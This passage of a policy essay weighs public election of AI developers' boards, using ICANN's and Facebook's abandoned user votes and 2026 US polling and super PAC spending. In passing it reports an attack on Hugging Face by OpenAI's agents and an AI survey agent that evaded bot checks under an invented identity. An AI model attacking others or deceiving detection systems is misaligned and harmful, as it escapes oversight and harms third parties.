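In October the board adopted new bylaws by 15 votes to three, as ICANN's *Regular Meeting of the Board Minutes 31 October 2002* (2002) shows. The change needed 12 votes. Katoh, Campos and Quaynor again voted with the majority, but they could not have stopped it:

votes for the new bylaws if all five elected directors had opposed them = 15 − 3 = 12

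If users had elected directors to all nine seats in the original plan, those nine could have saved the elections by voting together, because the other ten directors would have been two short of the number required to end them. El-Sayed's plan would give public directors a majority, which would protect them from this kind of vote as long as they stayed united.

Chiu (2002) explained in *ICANN approves new bylaws that eschew public elections* that, under the new system, a Nominating Committee and several specialised "Supporting Organizations" would choose the directors. The Nominating Committee fills eight seats. Users got an advisory committee, which at first could send only a non-voting representative to the board. Since 2010, organised groups of users have also chosen one voting director.

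Defenders of the change said that users could influence ICANN more by joining its discussions than by voting every few years. *A Study on Public Participation in ICANN*, an early test of this claim by Palfrey, Chen and colleagues, reviewed about 100,000 messages that users had posted to ICANN's email lists and forums. It found no strong connection between whether comments supported or opposed a proposal and what the board decided. Comments may still have changed details, but people who can only comment cannot remove a director who ignores them.

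### Facebook's 30% rule

Facebook's votes began with a dispute over its new terms of use. In February 2009 users accused the company of claiming permanent rights over whatever they posted. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, withdrew the terms and promised users a say in replacing them.

Under the resulting rule, Facebook would hold a vote if more than 7,000 users commented on a proposed change to its main policies. The result was binding if more than 30% of active users voted, and advisory otherwise. Users could not propose policies themselves or choose directors, whom shareholders elected.

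Facebook held three votes:

| Vote | Question | Votes cast | Active users | Turnout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | New governing documents or the old terms? | About 666,000 | About 200 million | 0.33% | 74% for the new documents |
| June 2012 | New privacy policy or the existing one? | About 343,000 | About 900 million | 0.04% | 87% for the existing policy |
| December 2012 | End user voting, among other changes? | About 669,000 | About 1 billion | 0.07% | 88% against |

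Facebook followed the majority in 2009, although it didn't have to. In both 2012 votes it did what most voters had opposed. The last vote fell short by a huge margin:

votes needed = 30% × 1 billion = 300 million

votes needed ÷ votes cast = 300 million ÷ 669,000 ≈ 450

Turnout would have had to be about 450 times higher for users to keep their vote. Even in 2009, when Facebook was much smaller, it would have had to be 90 times higher. In 2012 Facebook argued that the system rewarded the number of comments over their quality, and that regulators around the world now supervised the company. Both points had some truth. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems had triggered the June vote by getting users, many of them German speakers, to post the same demand. But Facebook could have raised the number of comments required and kept the votes.

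A turnout threshold also rewards people for not voting. Suppose a company has 100 users, of whom 25 oppose a change and ten support it. If all 35 vote, turnout is 35% and the opponents win. If only the opponents vote, turnout is 25%, the result doesn't count and the change goes ahead. Quorums at electric cooperatives help sitting directors in the same way.

Like Sacramento's voters, Facebook's users only had to choose between two options, but hardly anyone took part. Most people probably either never noticed the votes or doubted they would matter, and after June 2012 they had good reason to doubt it.

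### What a law could fix

ICANN's directors and Facebook's managers could abolish the votes because they had created them. If a federal law required elected directors, only Congress could end the elections, although AI companies could lobby it to do so. The law would also have to specify who runs the election and how the company must notify voters, because otherwise a developer could keep the vote but make it hard to find.

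A law could also omit a turnout threshold like Facebook's. ICANN had none, so 130 voters could fill Africa's seat. Every region got a director, but a director chosen by so few people had a very weak mandate. Neither approach solves low turnout, and a worldwide vote could not be held alongside a general election, the way Nebraska's power district elections are.

Checking identity would also be harder worldwide. An American election could use the existing voter rolls, which would avoid most of the trouble ICANN had with its list. But Congress could not make other governments supply their rolls for a worldwide electorate like the one Sam Altman had in mind in 2016, and some governments have no rolls that outsiders would trust.

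In an American election, party campaigns would replace campaigns by country. In a worldwide election, a law could limit spending and forbid employers to instruct their staff about voting, but it would be harder to enforce in Tokyo or Beijing.

### Telling voters from AI agents

Facebook checked only that a voter had an account. In August 2012 it told investors that about 83 million accounts, or 8.7% of the total, were duplicates, fakes or otherwise not genuine. That was more than 120 times the number of votes cast in December. Nobody seems to have used these accounts to swing the result, perhaps because there was little to gain from rigging a vote that didn't bind the company.

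Cheating in ICANN's 2000 election was tedious, because someone who wanted 1,000 false votes had to fill in 1,000 forms, run 1,000 email accounts and collect 1,000 letters. AI agents can now do nearly all of this, though they can't collect the letters. In November 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood reported that an AI agent he had built to answer online surveys passed 99.8% of the questions meant to catch careless or automated respondents. The agent kept up a consistent invented identity and cost about five cents a survey. A registration system that identifies real people by their online behaviour would probably fail.

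The postal letter has therefore become a more useful check, though it is slow and works badly where the post is unreliable. Passports and national identity cards are better evidence, but many people have neither, and people in repressive countries might not want a record of how they took part. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is designed for this problem. It scans people's irises to give each person a single digital identity, and it began offering scans in several American cities in 2025. But if OpenAI's board election used World, a company Altman co-founded would help decide who could vote for the board that employs him.

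AI also changes the campaign. ICANN's candidates answered questions on a public forum, where some people already complained about the volume of posts. In 2025 it emerged that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum, some under invented identities such as a trauma counsellor. A candidate's supporters could do this on a far larger scale, and voters would struggle to tell how many people really held a view. But AI could also translate every candidate's answers into every voter's language, removing one of the main barriers in the 2000 vote.

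Better identity checks would not have caught the Japanese employees whose companies told them how to vote, because each was a real person casting one vote. A polling booth gives employees some protection from this pressure because nobody can watch them vote, but they have very little protection in an online election where people can vote from a work computer.

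## The 2026 US elections: public concern about AI and industry money

Electing an AI developer's board could improve safety only if voters cared about the dangers, could tell which candidates would reduce them, and heard from more than the richest side. The 2026 US elections are the best available test of these conditions, although nobody ran for an AI company's board that year. Americans told pollsters that AI worried them, while AI companies, investors and safety-minded donors spent tens of millions of dollars on candidates for Congress.

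### What Americans fear

Most Americans say they are worried that AI could be catastrophic. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% of US adults were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

The wording matters because it is easy to agree that something "could potentially" happen. The political magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters a stricter question between 29 May and 3 June, and 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The survey also predates the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July, so the attack may explain some of the difference.

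When Quinnipiac asked people who fear an AI catastrophe which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. A board would have to address the first risk largely by deciding who can use a model and for what, and the second by deciding whether the model is safe to run at all.

Everyday harms worry people at least as much. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October poll of US adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. In March, a Quinnipiac University poll (2026) had found that 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI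 Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that growing majorities in the March poll feared damage to education. This worry concerns children, but it is different from fearing that a chatbot will harm them.

Data centres are the most local of these worries. Of the 1,397 adults in the March poll, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). Their reasons included electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%). A director who reduced the risk of catastrophe would not address either concern by doing so.

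Polls suggest there is plenty of support for cautious directors. In the October poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. Quinnipiac found in September that 86% would require developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. It also found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. But answering a poll requires no sacrifice, and some of the same people might feel differently about a director who had delayed a product they used at work.

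### How AI ranked against other issues

Jain's poll shows how little the fear of extinction affected voters' priorities. Only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two:

thought extinction likely and ranked AI in the top two = 27% − 25% = 2%

So more than nine in ten of the voters who expected AI to wipe out humanity put at least two other issues ahead of it. Most of the 6% who ranked AI highly must have had another reason, perhaps jobs. Some people may not have meant their answer about extinction literally, or may have thought no politician could do anything about it.

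After the election, two polls seemed to conflict on how much AI mattered to voters. *AISN #85*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes in his firm's survey, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

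Both can be true, because a voter can call half a dozen things major factors, but only a few can have mainly decided their vote. More people in the first poll named corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war than named AI. *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026), a survey of 3,000 midterm voters for the progressive pollster Navigator, also found that the cost of living came first, followed by healthcare, corruption, immigration and Iran. The 56% figure also combines AI with data centres, so it includes people whose only complaint was a higher electricity bill.

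AI's low ranking among voters' concerns matters less for a board election than for a congressional one, because voters would not be weighing AI against inflation and immigration. But the polls suggest that they would often put jobs and data centres ahead of catastrophic risk.

Voters did act on AI when the question was narrow and local. In November, they sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. As in Sacramento's referendum on its reactor, people voted yes or no on something they could see or at least picture, which is easier than choosing a director.

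### Who paid for the campaigns

Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network on the industry's side is Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. The largest on the other side is Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. It includes a nonprofit, Public First Action, and each network has one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, sets out the donors and results:

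| Network | Main donors | Results in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million | Lost the South Carolina Senate race and House races in Montana and North Carolina; won one in Florida and some safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to Public First Action | Four Democrats won; one Republican won and four lost |
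| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Every candidate they opposed lost |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

Federal filings showed that AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on races by 6 November. Groups that wanted tighter rules spent $44.4 million (61%) of this, and the industry's side spent the other $27.9 million. The writer Molly White puts the total higher, at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

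Donations were much larger than spending on candidates. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), by the Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter rules on political money, counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors. Some of that money remains unspent. Leading the Future began with about $100 million in August 2025 and had just over $20 million left after the election. Groups can also spend on lobbying or issue adverts, which don't appear in the totals for candidates.

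Much of the money on the cautious side came from Anthropic, which is itself a frontier developer, so the 61% is weak evidence that cautious candidates would not be outspent in a board election. Board elections would give companies a new reason to spend, since each could support candidates for its rivals' boards. Anthropic could fund candidates who would slow OpenAI down, and OpenAI's investors could do the same to Anthropic. Voters would then have to decide whether a call for caution reflected concern about safety, a competitor's interests, or both.

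### The races where AI policy was at stake

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law on AI safety. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

The result was a defeat for Bores and for the side that spent more, but not clearly for AI regulation, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores argued in an interview with The Intercept that all this money had drawn more attention to AI as a political issue, which, if true, means that attacks intended to weaken support for AI regulation helped it instead.

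In South Carolina's Senate race, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million for the Republican, Darline Graham. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. In Michigan, the pro-AI group Alliance for a Better Future spent about $1 million supporting Mike Rogers, who lost to El-Sayed. El-Sayed wanted to take control of AI companies' boards away from their shareholders. That seems to have made little difference to the result, though $1 million is not much to spend on a Senate race.

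Leading the Future mostly avoided close contests. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises The Intercept's analysis of federal filings, which found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The two main networks had spent $50.7 million in primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores.

### Did the money matter?

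Gage warns that the effect of AI money on these results is hard to separate from the Democratic wave of 2026, in which Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. The results therefore don't establish that the money was useless or even harmful, although Sam Altman said in October that it was clearly not working.

Public First's record shows the difficulty, because a candidate's party was a better guide to the result than which AI network supported them. Public First supported candidates of both parties for broadly the same reason. Of those Gage names, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat supported by Leading the Future, won the seat that Public First's Republican, Scott Singer, was seeking.

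Figures on defeated incumbents have the same problem. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress on AI and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next day were AI "boosters". But Republicans in general leaned towards that position on data centres. To show that this position lost them votes, one would need to compare them with more sceptical Republicans in similar districts.

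Counting wins can also make money look more powerful than it is. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examined Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network, whose strategy the AI industry has copied. Fairshake said its candidates had won 92% of their races, but White found that they had won all 74 races where they were the favourites and only ten of the 18 competitive ones.

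As a baseline, *Did the money win?* (PaidForPolitics, 2026) covers spending by every kind of outside group and finds that the side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races, or 69%. But only 44% of the $3.2 billion that groups spent in the general election supported winners, because some of the largest sums were spent on losing candidates. Neither figure measures the effect of money on results. As in utility commission races, donors often back the favourite, which raises the first figure. They also spend heavily on candidates who are in trouble, which lowers the second.

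The results show that a few million dollars could not rescue industry-backed candidates in a hostile year. They don't show how the same money would affect a quiet election where voters know nothing about the candidates, such as the utility commission races in which power companies and their allies have often been the main donors. They also can't show how the spending affects the winners. A member of Congress who saw $8.1 million spent against Bores may hesitate to sponsor an AI bill, and one who received help in a safe seat may feel grateful. Directors facing re-election could react similarly.

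### What voters could learn about the candidates

Campaign spending can help voters if it tells them something relevant, but much of this spending probably didn't. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One advert praised a Democrat in Utah because he had "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's movement, and another promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Voters could learn nothing about AI policy from either phrase.

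It was also hard to find out who was paying. The Intercept reported that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

Party labels would not give voters the information they need to judge board candidates. Newsweek found that Republican and Democratic lawmakers had similar average views on AI safety, regulation, jobs and national security, and differed clearly only on data centres. Few people in the October poll thought that either party was better at handling AI. Republican and Democratic voters do differ in how worried they are. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats in a September poll called the risks of AI very serious,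 compared with 29% of Republicans. If the parties move further apart on safety, their labels will become more informative, but voters still won't be able to use them to judge whether a candidate can understand a technical report.

### The price of reaching voters in a board election

A board election with low turnout would be much cheaper to influence than a congressional one, relative to the number of people it affects. Suppose Congress gave every adult citizen a vote on AI developers' boards and held the election by post, separately from any other. The cost of reaching the voters depends on four assumptions:

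- About 240 million people can vote.
- Turnout is 5%, a little below the record at the Salt River Project in Phoenix.
- A campaign can't tell exactly who will vote, so it has to contact two people for every one who does.
- It sends each of them three letters, at 75 cents a letter including printing and postage.

voters = 240 million × 5% = 12 million

people to contact = 12 million × 2 = 24 million

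cost = 24 million × 3 × $0.75 = $54 million

That is about twice what the industry's super PACs spent on races in 2026, but a little over half of what Leading the Future started with and less than a third of the $180 million that AI companies and their backers gave. It is roughly 0.01% of what OpenAI was worth in 2025. One letter could recommend candidates for every seat at every developer, so filling 30 seats would not cost 30 times as much.

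Turnout has the largest effect on the total. At 1%, roughly the Salt River Project's level in 2024, the same campaign would cost $10.8 million. At 50%, which is plausible if the seats were on the November ballot, it would cost $540 million, and voters would also be getting letters from every other candidate. This is a strong argument for holding board elections at the same time as general elections, as Nebraska does.

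Reaching voters isn't the same as persuading them. If a cautious candidate were ahead by 55% to 45%, the industry's candidate would need just over 5% of voters to switch:

voters who must switch = 12 million × 5% = 600,000

cost for each = $54 million ÷ 600,000 = $90

Three letters might not change that many minds, and the other side could send letters too. Public First and its allies spent nearly enough in 2026 to pay for a campaign of this size. Two well-funded campaigns would probably raise turnout, as they did in Phoenix, which would make the election more expensive to influence. The greater danger is an election in which only one side spends. That becomes more likely after the first few elections, once reporters and small donors have lost interest.

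### Judging directors who hold secrets

Even well-informed voters would not see much of the evidence that directors use. Suppose a developer lets an outside evaluator study its internal data, and the evaluator concludes that AI is doing much of the company's research, which is making its models improve faster. The company lets the evaluator publish this conclusion but blacks out most of the evidence, saying the details could help other developers speed up too.

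If publishing the evidence would make every developer faster, keeping it secret is arguably safer. But the evidence concerns whether AI development is getting too fast to control, which is one of the most important questions a board could face.

Elected directors could see the full version if the law gave them a clear right to the company's records, so that they didn't have to sue for access as Karl Auerbach did at ICANN. They could question the researchers, ask the evaluator about the missing passages, and press for a delay, but they could not tell voters why they wanted one. A director who leaked the evidence might help rivals, break the law and lose the staff's trust.

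Voters would then have to judge directors mainly by results, which can be misleading when disasters are rare. Suppose a model has a one in 50 chance of causing a catastrophe. A director who approves it has a 49 in 50 chance of looking right. A director who blocks it can never prove that anything would have gone wrong, and users will notice only that the product is late. Over several elections, voters could reasonably replace the director who blocked the model and keep the one who approved it.

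The obvious reply is that voters already judge officials who hold secrets. Presidents and the senators who oversee the spy agencies see intelligence they can't share, and elected prosecutors know things about open cases that they can't discuss. Voters rely on what they know of these people's character, on the results they can see, and on rivals who have access to the same secrets and can object. Few people think the classified part of the job is a reason not to elect presidents.

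This reply rules out the claim that secrecy makes elections pointless. Directors from opposing slates could watch one another, and a director could publicly record a dissent without giving the reasons. But a dissent without reasons is a weak warning. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Americans would be angry when they learned how the government was secretly interpreting a surveillance law. He could not explain what he meant, and most people found out only in 2013, from a leak.

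A president also makes thousands of decisions in public, on taxes, appointments and wars, so voters have plenty of other evidence to judge them by. A director of an AI developer has hardly any public duties, and the decisions that matter most for safety would often be the most secret. Voters would have to take much of a director's work on trust, and a Quinnipiac poll in September found that only 24% of Americans had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies.

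Two rules could make directors easier to judge. The first is delayed publication. A law could require companies to publish most redacted information before the directors who saw it stand for re-election. AI changes so quickly that evidence that would help a rival today may be common knowledge in two years. The law would need exceptions for information that stays dangerous, such as instructions for making a weapon.

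The second is to let outside evaluators publish their conclusions even when they can't publish the evidence. The company should not be able to veto these conclusions, even when they contradict its own account of the risks. If directors' votes were public too, voters could compare them with the evaluators' conclusions. But shareholders, reporters and regulators could use the same information to judge an unelected board.
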